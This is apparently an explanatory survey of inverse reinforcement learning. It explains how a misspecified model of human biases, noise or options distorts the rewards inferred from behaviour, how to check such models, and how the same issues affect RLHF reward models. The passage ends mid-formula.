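A model of a person can fit their choices perfectly and still give the wrong goal. Suppose someone can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 three steps later, and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.7 per step. The later reward is worth 2 × 0.7³, or 0.686, when they choose, so with β = 1 they take the immediate reward about 58% of the time. An observer knows that the immediate reward is 1 and that β = 1, but assumes a discount factor of 0.95. To explain the same 58%, the observer must infer a later reward of 0.686 / 0.95³, or about 0.80. The observer concludes that the person likes the later reward less than the immediate one, when they like it twice as much.

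Any assumed discount factor above about 0.88 reverses the ranking like this. A factor of 0.8 gives a later reward of 1.34, which is too low but still ranks the two correctly. More data does not help. If the observer starts out thinking the later reward is equally likely to be 2 or 0.80, after a hundred typical choices the odds against the true value of 2 are about 460,000 to 1.

### How a bias can reveal a preference

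Impatience does no harm in this example if the observer knows the correct discount factor, and a known bias can even help. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased and rational people to see whose rewards were easier to infer. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning several steps ahead:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

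V(s) is the value of state s, P is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and γ is the discount factor. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | Biases that change it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action (max) | Random errors, as in the Boltzmann-rational model |
| Probabilities (P) | Optimism, pessimism, a mistaken sense of control |
| Reward (r) | Weighing losses more than gains, responding too little to large amounts |
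| Adding later rewards to the present one | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| Discount factor (γ) | Several kinds of short-sightedness |

For example, optimists multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(ω · value) and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. If one outcome of a fair coin toss is worth one unit more than the other, an optimist with ω = 1 acts as if the better outcome had a probability of 73%.

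Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knows a person's bias can learn more from that person than from a rational one, given enough data. In 20 small random environments, this was true for at least one strength of every bias they tested except the distorted view of gains and losses. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

A driving simulation shows why. A driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the observer tries to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. The next table shows the probability the observer gave to the true weight, as a geometric average. That probability started at 25%.

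| How far ahead the driver plans | Probability of the true weight |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars however much they cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing about that preference. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot, because their short-sightedness made their behavior depend on what they wanted.

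Random errors can have the same effect. Suppose one option is worth nothing and another is worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational person always takes the valuable option, so the observer can't learn how valuable it is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so with enough data the observer can tell the three values apart. Chan and colleagues proved that the difference in information can be arbitrarily large. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, though nobody has tested how well people could do this.

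### Mistaking a bias for noise

The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues replaced the correct model with a Boltzmann-rational one, the observer often did worse than if it had made no inference. The choice of model mattered far more than which bias the person had.

One of their examples is a grid with a large reward at the top and a smaller one at the bottom. A short-sighted person sees only the bottom one and goes there. A Boltzmann observer assumes the person weighed both and concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

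An approximately correct model was often enough. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed random (Boltzmann) errors. Modeling short-sightedness as a fixed horizon when it was really steep discounting, or the reverse, also did better than assuming Boltzmann errors.

These comparisons may overstate the loss from assuming noise, because the Boltzmann observer always used β = 10. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β can partly make up for some biases, so an observer who can measure β should expect a smaller loss from those biases.

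### Whether a nearly correct model is good enough

Those Boltzmann observers were badly wrong about the person. Hong and colleagues asked whether a model that is only slightly wrong gives a reward that is only slightly wrong. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π̂(a))

Here π(a) is the true probability that the person takes action a, and π̂(a) is the probability under the observer's model with the true reward. D is zero if the two agree everywhere. In the discounting example, the person takes the immediate reward 58% of the time, but the observer's model predicts 33% with the true later reward of 2, so D is 0.13. Hong and colleagues measured the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

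The paper's first theorem is discouraging. It applies to any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recorded actions. However small a limit we set on D, some person could stay within it, have each recorded action as their most likely one, and still lead the observer to a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they prefer low numbers or high ones. Suppose the person prefers low numbers and is Boltzmann-rational, except that they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window next to 1. If the window covers a trillionth of the range, they pick from it about once in 1,700 choices, and D is only about 0.01. Narrowing the window makes D as small as we like. But if the only choice the observer sees is one from the window,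 the observer infers that the person prefers high numbers.

This failure is unlikely because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions, and a new record would almost never include the window. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that would rule out such cases.

### A limit on the error

The condition is strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must curve downward everywhere by at least some amount c. So once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. For instance, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla. The condition can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when the goal's reward is below 4 or above 6, but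 not in between.

When both the person and the model meet the condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · D

where D is now an average over the states that the person visits. With unlimited data, the argument is short. The observer picks the reward that fits best. Because the curves bend downward, a reward at distance d from that one must fit worse by at least (c / 2) · d². The true reward fits worse than a perfect prediction by exactly D, so it can't fit worse than the observer's choice by more than D. Therefore (c / 2) · d² ≤ D.

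The discounting example meets the condition. If the observer considers later rewards between 0 and 3, c is about 0.105, and the theorem limits the error to 1.6. The actual error of 1.2 is within that limit, but the observer can still rank the two rewards in the wrong order.

The limit is also weak when people choose reliably. For a choice between two options with β = 1, 2/c is about 10 if the options differ by at most one unit, and about 300 if they can differ by as much as five. The same problem arose with the rational person who always took the valuable option.

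To apply the theorem to impatience, Hong and colleagues proved a limit on D for an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor:

D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (maximum reward) · |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂) · (1 − γ))

With five actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed factor γ̂ of 0.95 and a true factor γ of 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 2 · 5 · 1 · 0.05 / (0.05 · 0.1) = 100. An observer who treated all five actions as equally likely would have a D of at most log 5, or 1.6. With a true factor of 0.9, the formula gives a limit below 1.6 only if the assumed factor is at most about 0.0016 too high. In the discounting example, it gives 133, about a thousand times the actual value of D. The limit shrinks to zero as the assumed factor approaches the true one, so the error does too, but the limit is usually too loose to help an observer judge how far to trust an inferred reward.

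### Tests on simulated and real people

The experiments give a better idea of typical errors. In the first set, Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid toward a goal worth 3. Lava squares and a stopping place worth 1 lay on the way, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some people underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal even when it was wiser to stop. Others discounted too steeply and stopped too soon. The observer assumed neither bias and tried to infer the goal's value. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with D, and small values of D came with small errors.

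The same pattern appeared in the Lunar Lander game, where the observer tried to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 recorded actions. One kind of simulated pilot misjudged the engines' power, and another had not finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing the game and trained a network to imitate their combined play. These players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues first gave the observer a model of a nearly perfect pilot, then gradually mixed in the imitation of the real players. The error in the inferred position fell as the model became more like those players.

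This is encouraging but limited evidence. The researchers improved the model by mixing in the policy that had produced the data, so it could only get closer to the truth. Somebody building a model from psychology might correct one bias and leave another. Every test also had only one unknown number, so an unmodeled bias had little chance to be mistaken for an unusual preference.

Hong and colleagues conclude that if their condition holds, refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. The theorem does not quite support this, because refining the model lowers the upper bound on the error but not necessarily the error itself. Suppose one model is badly wrong about how often a woman takes the stairs at work but right about how she chooses a café, while another is right about the stairs but slightly wrong about the cafés. The second model may have the lower D, but it gives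 the wrong answer about her taste in cafés.

### Small errors that reverse the advice

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard by asking when an observer with unlimited data is sure to infer a reward with exactly the same best policies as the true one. They proved that, with nearly any human model, this guarantee fails if the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what actions do. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to similar policies, but left the question open.

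They answered it a year later in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). If the discount factor the observer assumes differs at all from the true one, the observer will make a large error for some rewards.

Suppose someone is considering a course that takes 100 units of effort now and brings a benefit of 150.9 four years later. With a discount factor of 0.90 per year, the benefit is worth 99 today, so the course has a net value of −1 and they usually decline. An observer who knows the effort required but assumes a factor of 0.91 infers a benefit of 144.4, about 4% too low, because that is worth 99 today at 0.91. If an adviser then plans with 0.91, the course has a net value of −1 under the inferred benefit but +3.5 under the true one. The error of 0.01 in the discount factor therefore leads the adviser to advise against a course it should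 recommend.

The error matters so much because the net value is a small difference between two large amounts. The same applies to many important decisions, such as having an operation or moving to another country.

Errors about what actions do can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate imagine a floor so slippery that someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose one person gets a reward of 3 for moving straight right and 0 for either diagonal, while another gets −3 for moving straight right and 3 for either diagonal. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average to both, so they behave identically. On a dry floor, where trying to go right always moves them straight right, the first would want to go right and the second would not. An observer who watched them on the slippery floor but thought it was dry could attribute the wrong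 preference to either of them.

An observer with the correct discount factor and a correct account of the floor can still infer the wrong goal if they are slightly wrong about how the person chooses. If β = 1, someone who prefers a café by 0.01 goes there 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers the alternative by 0.01 goes to the café 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the model can therefore lead the observer to infer the opposite preference. Neither person cares much where they go, but Skalse and Abate proved that the problem remains when the reward has any fixed size. Large amounts can cancel out, as they nearly do in the course example, and leave only a tiny difference to guide the person's choice.

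### Why the conclusions differ

The two groups' theorems do not contradict each other. They start from different assumptions, of which four matter most.

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. If the observer didn't know the cost or benefit of the course to the would-be student, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 0 would explain the behavior as well as a cost of 100 and a benefit of 150.9. The two explanations lead to the same advice at a discount factor of 0.90 but to opposite advice at 0.91.

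The number of unknowns also matters. Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a set of parameters, and each of their tests has only one parameter. Skalse and Abate's main results allow any reward, including huge amounts that nearly cancel. They acknowledge that a narrower set of rewards could exclude the troublesome cases, but the observer must be sure that the true reward is in that set. For example, if only one event in the environment has any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

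The groups also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward by 100 greatly changes its parameters without changing any preference, whereas rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but express opposite preferences. They use a measure called STARC, which first removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. In the discounting example, the error of 1.2 is within the limit set by Hong and colleagues' theorem, but the STARC distance with a discount factor of 0.95 is 1, the maximum. STARC is the better measure for someone who plans to act on the inferred reward, because a small STARC distance guarantees a small loss.

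Finally, the effect of an error in the inferred reward depends on the environment where the reward is used. Hong and colleagues did not measure how well a policy based on the inferred reward would perform, because some new environment could always magnify a small error. Skalse and Abate's measure applies to one environment at a time, and they showed that even a correct human model of the standard kind cannot guarantee the right policy in every new environment. But a large error can have little effect in a familiar environment. In one of Chan and colleagues' driving tests, the inferred weights pointed in a very different direction from the true ones (a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction). The route based on them still scored 0.86, on a scale where the best route scores 1 and driving straight on at a constant speed scores 0.

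Skalse and Abate's results concern what could happen for some reward, so they can't be used to estimate how often large errors occur. Hong and colleagues' experiments measure typical errors, but only in simple tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle, which is a fair reading of the theorems but not of Hong and colleagues' experiments. The paper proposes learning a direct map from behavior to reward on tasks where the reward is known. An observer who needs to estimate one or two well-understood quantities has reason to expect that a better human model will help, but one who fits a flexible reward with thousands of parameters has no such assurance.

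### Being wrong about the person's options

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and who never notices the cheaper packet with more peanuts. An observer who assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

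Freedman and colleagues simulated people who chose the best route they knew of across grids with patches of lava, while the observer had a different list of possible routes. They measured regret as the reward lost because the observer had the wrong list. The table shows the average over 24 cases of each kind. The "best route" is the best one on either list.

| Observer's list compared with the person's | Did the person know the best route? | Average regret |
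|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Yes | 0.04 |
| Longer | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Longer | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different | No | 2.06 |

Negative regret means the wrong list happened to help. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the observer did. If the person knows the best route and it is on both lists, they choose it whichever list they have. In that case, swapping the two lists reverses the sign of the regret, so the average is exactly zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

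The worst outcomes occur when the person's choice is the worst route on the observer's list. Suppose someone knows only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. The observer doesn't know about the other route and thinks the person turned down several shorter routes with less lava, so the observer infers that the person wants a long walk through lava. A few such cases account for most of the high average of 2.06 in the last row, which makes that figure imprecise. One of them had a regret of 24.7.

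Freedman and colleagues suggest listing too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But a list that is too long can still mislead the observer, as it does with the peanut shopper and the woman who has never noticed the first café. Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end. The observer's list had one extra route, which avoided the lava entirely. Regret was 0.67, about three times the average for errors of that kind with random lists.

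Another approach is to leave open which options the person considered. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) describes an economic model in which the observer assumes only that the person considered at least a certain number of options. If someone picks one of five cafés and considered at least two, the observer learns only that it isn't their least favorite. This conclusion is weak, but it holds whichever two or more cafés they considered.

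### Which mistakes are harmless

β is the safest parameter to get wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that if only β is wrong in a Boltzmann-rational model, an observer with unlimited data still ranks all policies correctly. Villin and colleagues note that the error only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change any preferences.

This no longer holds if the observer compares the reward with something on a fixed scale, such as the known disutility of an extra walk, or combines several kinds of evidence. Suppose someone is careless in demonstrations (β = 0.5) and careful in comparisons (β = 4), but the observer assumes β = 1 for both. The observer infers 0.5 for a preference worth 1 unit shown in demonstrations and 2 for a preference worth 0.5 shown in comparisons, so the smaller preference looks four times as large as the bigger one.

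The Boltzmann-rational model also tolerates errors that don't follow its formula. Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best one most often. Suppose someone chooses their favorite of three lunches 50% of the time, their second favorite 20% and their least favorite 30%. The observer will rank the last two in the wrong order but still identify the favorite. A model of perfect choice tolerates no error, which is a good reason to allow for noise even when its form is unknown.

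The severe mistakes involve people who don't usually take the action that is best under the observer's assumptions. An impatient person usually takes the smaller reward, a shopper who has not noticed the better packet always buys the worse one, and the simulated agent that needed the light only to see made the same detour every time. An observer of reaching who leaves out signal-dependent noise can also get the average movement wrong.

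Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a false reward may do no damage in a system that only imitates the person. The observer who thought the later reward was worth 0.80 predicted the person's choices perfectly while the wait was three steps. But if the wait falls to one step, the person will choose the later reward 60% of the time, and the observer will predict 44%.

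## Checking a fitted model before relying on it

That observer could have found the mistake by shortening the wait and watching what the person did. Changing the situation takes effort, so it makes sense to start with checks that need only a computer and the existing records. But a wrong model can pass all of those checks, as a small example shows.

A man at a canteen takes soup on 73% of days and salad on the rest. The salad bar is behind a pillar. Perhaps he always sees both options, prefers soup by one unit, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Or perhaps he prefers salad by one unit, with the same β, but notices the salad bar on only 37% of days. He would then take soup on 27% of the days when he notices the salad bar and on every day when he doesn't, which also comes to 73%. The table shows how often he would take soup under each explanation if the canteen moved the salad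 bar.

| Explanation | Salad bar behind the pillar | Salad bar next to the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers soup, always sees both | 73% | 73% |
| Prefers salad, often misses it | 73% | 27% |

The two explanations fit equally well however many lunches the observer records in the present canteen. After the move, each lunch changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. If the odds start even, ten lunches with three soups and seven salads bring them to about 55 to 1 in favor of the explanation that he prefers salad.

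### Recovering known values from simulated behavior

The first check is to choose values for the reward and the limitation, simulate a person who has them, and see whether fitting the model to the simulated behavior returns the same values. If it doesn't, the program may contain an error, the record may be too short, or different values may produce the same behavior. An observer who treated both the man's taste and his attention as unknown would find that many combinations give 73%. The check would not reveal the pillar to an observer who assumed that the man always sees both dishes, because the simulated man would see both too and the fit would recover his taste accurately. Nor can the check show that real people follow the model, since the simulated person does so by construction.

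The check has exposed a serious weakness in a popular shortcut for recovering movement costs. The shortcut avoids the slow two-level method by using the fact that no small change to the best movement can lower its total cost. This fact gives a set of equations, and the shortcut finds the weights that come closest to satisfying them for the recorded movement. It works on a perfect recording, but *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) cites simulations from *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, Daney and Charpillet, 2022) in which noise of only 0.1° in the joint angles led to large errors in both the weights and the movement.

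This is partly because many cost functions depend on acceleration. If a camera records an angle every hundredth of a second and one reading is off by 0.1°, the arm appears to accelerate at 2,000 degrees per second squared. The acceleration in a smooth 90° turn lasting 1.2 seconds peaks at about 360.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet keep the equations but search for the weights and a nearby optimal movement together, so the noisy recording itself no longer has to satisfy the equations. They tested this on a simulated two-joint arm with five candidate cost functions and noise from 0.1° to 10°. Each fit took about half a second, compared with eight seconds for the two-level method. The error in the movement grew in proportion to the noise, and the weights were usually close to the true ones. At some noise levels, though, the weights were not close even when the movement matched well. The researchers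 attribute this to cost functions that favor similar movements, such as those for joint velocity and joint jerk, and suggest fitting several reaches at once.

The test used only one simulated reach at each noise level, and the noise was in the recording rather than in the muscles, so the results provide little evidence about signal-dependent noise. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) applies the same kind of check to a simulated walker with five body segments and known costs.

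### Telling rival models apart

An observer comparing several models can simulate people under each one, fit all the models to every simulated record, and count how often the model that generated a record fits it best. In the canteen example, this would happen half the time, so the records cannot show which model is correct.

This check would help with the disagreement about whether people save energy when they reach. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the fitting problem may not be sensitive enough to identify a cost on joint energy. If fits to simulated people who do save energy often showed no energy cost, finding none in a fit to real people would be only weak evidence that they don't save energy.

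Comparing models cannot reveal that all of them are wrong. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that can. The test measures how far a recorded movement is from the nearest movement that some weighting of the candidate costs would make optimal. In the cursor task, a person with steady hands who minimizes a weighted sum of squared error and effort will stop somewhere between 0 and 10 centimeters, whatever the weights. If the person is recorded stopping at 11 centimeters, with measurements accurate to 0.1, no weighting can explain it and the list of costs is missing something.

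The exact distance is hard to compute for realistic movements, because a search can get stuck before it finds the nearest one. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues therefore also compute a lower limit on the true distance. If even this limit is larger than the acceptable error, the observer can reject the whole set of costs. In an example with five costs and 100 noisy points, the average distance was 4.09 and the lower limit was 3.78. The shortcut gave 6.98, which would have made the set look worse than it was. The published tests are toy problems with bowl-shaped quadratic costs. A small distance is weak support for a set of costs, because a long enough list of costs can fit almost any movement.

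### Comparing simulated with real behavior

Next, the observer simulates behavior with the fitted model and compares it with the record. The averages, the spread, the order of events and the rare cases should all match. If the man at the canteen ate soup for three weeks and then salad for one, both explanations in the table would fail, since neither produces long runs. Researchers often skip this step. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet note that users of the shortcut rarely compute the movement that their recovered weights imply.

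A mismatch may reflect information missing from the records rather than mistakes by the person. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, an observer may conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

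The method first fits one reward to all the records, then holds it fixed and looks for the smallest adjustment for each patient that would make the doctors' choices look close to optimal. A larger average adjustment suggests that the records lack more information. In simulated navigation tasks, the average was 1.2 when the records omitted one fact that determined one turn, 1.1 when they omitted one fact that determined two turns, and 2.7 when they omitted two facts that each determined one turn. For real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the average was 13.7 when the observer saw only the time, 13.6 after adding measurements that predicted treatment poorly, and 5.6 with every recorded measurement.

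The method assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal, so it treats any real errors they made as missing information. When all recorded measurements were included, the adjustments raised the match with the doctors' choices from 63% to 89%. That increase is not evidence of better prediction, because each adjustment was fitted to the same patient's treatments.

### Why good predictions are not enough

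A model that passes this comparison can still have the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right on 99 days. A model that includes the goal but wrongly predicts that the person will rest on two of the days is right on only 98. An observer who chose the more accurate model would pick the first and predict that the person would ignore a shortcut to the goal.

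Steinhardt and Evans accept that examining behavior more closely can favor the right model, since someone working toward a goal chooses particular tasks in a particular order, but they warn that this may not be enough. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the language models that best predicted text when they wrote treated it as a simple sequence of words. The records may also leave out the decisive events. A website's logs can record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or internship that followed.

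They also simulated a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an observer who allows only for random error is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it, this observer attributes all her behavior to very noisy choices and returns almost to the initial estimate of how much she cares. An observer who also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care. A sudden rise in the fitted noise is therefore a warning that the model may be treating a systematic pattern as error.

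### Collecting new evidence about the person

The remaining checks need new data. If a fitted limitation is real, a separate measurement should give a similar value. For example, the observer at the canteen could ask the man, as he pays, what was on offer that day. Such a comparison can reveal an error even when the model fits well, as when the perceptual noise inferred from tracking was more than twice the value from a separate test. But the two tasks may depend on different abilities, and measuring the limitation correctly doesn't confirm the inferred reward.

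The observer can also predict how a change in the situation will affect behavior, then make the change and check. Moving the salad bar should change how often the man notices the salad but not his tastes, so it separates the two explanations. A correct prediction supports the inferred reward only if the rival explanations would have led to different predictions. Predictions can improve entirely because the model describes the limitation better, as happened with the pedestrians whose inferred reward hardly changed.

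Some wrong rewards pass even this check. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would start again. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well in a wide range of situations, but most people would not want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes.

The last check is to use the inferred reward to plan something in a new environment and find out whether the person is satisfied. This is a harder test than prediction because a planner selects the options with the highest inferred reward, which tend to be ones whose reward has been overestimated. Testing should begin where mistakes do little harm, such as ordering lunch rather than choosing a career. The person's satisfaction is imperfect evidence, since Bob might be pleased with the cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans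 mention a common proposal to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period.

### Choosing situations that separate the candidates

Villin and colleagues give the observer a fixed list of environments. The observer watches the person at least once in each, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the observer knows how each environment works and how noisy the person's choices are.

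In one test, simulated people walked through 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Choosing mazes actively from the start reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. A version that cycled first and then chose actively caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The active method often picked mazes in which walls blocked all three goals. A simulated person in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all equally attractive, but a real person might give up.

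The benefit of active choice depends on how the environments differ. After 100 demonstrations in ten very mixed environments, the largest loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.13 with active choice, 0.20 with cycling and 0.24 with a single environment. When the ten differed from one another about equally, active choice and cycling both gave about 0.03. If no environment on the list reveals some part of the reward, more demonstrations cannot reveal it.

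An observer can learn about the reward from these choices only if the human model is right. At the canteen, an observer who assumed the man sees everything might keep changing the soup and never think of moving the salad bar. To test a limitation, the observer should include rival limitations among the candidates and choose a situation where their predictions differ.

### Asking about what is in doubt

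It may be easier to ask the person. In an example from Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, someone shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. They always keep the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The paper represents this with a separate rationality coefficient for each feature:

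P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · wᵢ · fᵢ(path))

Here fᵢ is the amount of feature i along the path, wᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably they attend to it. Only the product of βᵢ and wᵢ affects the path, so indifference and inattention look the same.

A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter. For each remaining feature, the robot measures how much it varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation in demonstrations from simulated people who do or do not attend to it. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it gives the new demonstrations more weight on that feature and the old ones more weight on the rest. In simulations, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random.

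Merker and colleagues also tested the idea with 12 people and a real robot arm. They scored the inferred reward on a scale where the available paths span a range of 1. The score improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The differences were statistically clear but small, and part of the benefit came from the extra weight on the named feature.

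The researchers told everyone in advance to care about all four features, and the robot always named the right one. The study therefore shows that a question can direct attention, but it did not test whether the answers reveal if someone overlooked a feature or didn't care about it. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop might keep the cup away from it just because the robot mentioned it.

### Keeping every reward that fits

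When neither new situations nor questions are possible, the observer can report all the rewards that remain plausible. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this without a formula for people's errors. They assume only an upper limit ε on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. A reward r stays in the set if, for every person,

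(best achievable total under r) − (this person's total under r) ≤ ε

Each additional person can only shrink the set. If the limits are correct, the true reward always stays in it.

Let d be the value of soup minus the value of salad. If d is positive, the man loses d on the 27% of days when he takes salad. If d is negative, he loses the same amount on the 73% of days when he takes soup. If his average loss is at most ε = 0.3 per lunch, d must lie between −0.41 and 1.11. This excludes the explanation in which he prefers salad by a full unit, because his average loss would then be 0.73. An observer who thinks the man may often overlook the salad should set ε higher. With ε = 0.75, the range is −1.03 to 2.78, which includes both explanations in the table and doesn't determine which dish he prefers.

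Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one. They measured how far the truly best routes fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.39 to 0.04, while a Boltzmann-style model's stayed at about 0.55. In a second test, they trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, based on demonstrators who could each use one of five tools correctly. It scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five. The Boltzmann-style model averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

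These successes depend on people having different gaps in their knowledge. If everyone misses the same shortcut, adding more people won't reveal it. The method also needs a realistic ε, which the researchers suggest tuning by trial and error when it is unknown. The set of rewards always includes useless ones, such as a reward that is equal everywhere, so both tests used only the reward that best separated the demonstrators from a much worse policy. This discards the information about what remains uncertain, which someone acting on the result may need.

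### Acting when the candidates disagree

An assistant may have to order the man's lunch before anyone moves the salad bar. Suppose his favorite dish is worth 1 to him, the other dish 0, and a cheese sandwich 0.7 under either explanation. If the two explanations are equally likely, soup and salad are each worth 0.5 on average, so the assistant should order the sandwich. An assistant that kept only the first explanation would order soup. The sandwich remains the best order until one explanation is more than 70% likely.

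If a question would settle the matter and the annoyance of being asked reduces the reward by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9. That is better than the sandwich, and better than guessing when the assistant is less than 90% sure. These averages also assume that a unit of reward is equally important under both explanations. Choices alone cannot confirm this, because they do not determine the scale of a reward.

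When the observer cannot assign probabilities, it can cautiously pick the action with the best worst case, which is again the sandwich. This rule works only with a short list of candidate rewards. If the list contains the exact opposite of every reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows, even the most cautious action can turn out badly.

Caution matters more when mistakes do more harm. If the wrong dish were worth −5 units to the man instead of 0, perhaps because it made him ill, the assistant should ask unless it was more than 98% sure.

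## Applying the method to human feedback on AI outputs

Developers also infer what people want from their behavior when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a human annotator picks the one they think is better. The developers use many such choices to infer a reward function, which scores answers, and then train the model to produce answers that score higher.

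### From choices to a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that scores an answer to a given prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to train and use one. The method assumes that annotators follow the Boltzmann-rational model for two options, usually with β fixed at 1. Developers call this the Bradley–Terry model. They adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then adjust the language model to write answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier behavior, since training on the score alone could ruin its grammar.

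A fixed β treats every choice as equally reliable. But the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the formula a local approximation to a complex process, because real choices also reflect tiredness, the wording of the instructions and disagreements about values, none of which is random error of a constant size.

### Why a fixed β cannot correct a shared bias

Psychologists tell people that Linda is outspoken, and that as a student she studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They then ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

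Suppose four annotators compare these two answers and three pick the wrong one. Let d be the reward of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The model fits best when it predicts that annotators pick the right answer a quarter of the time, so β · d = log(1/3), or about −1.1. The choices determine only this product, so changing β to another positive value rescales d but keeps it negative, meaning the wrong answer still has the higher reward.

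The result can change only if the choices have different values of β. When the two rewards are equal, each choice pulls d toward the answer it favors with a force of β/2. The fit has a single optimum, so the answer with the stronger total pull at that point gets the higher reward. One sound choice therefore outweighs three biased ones only if its β is more than three times as large as theirs.

### Lowering β for suspect choices

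Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each choice. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

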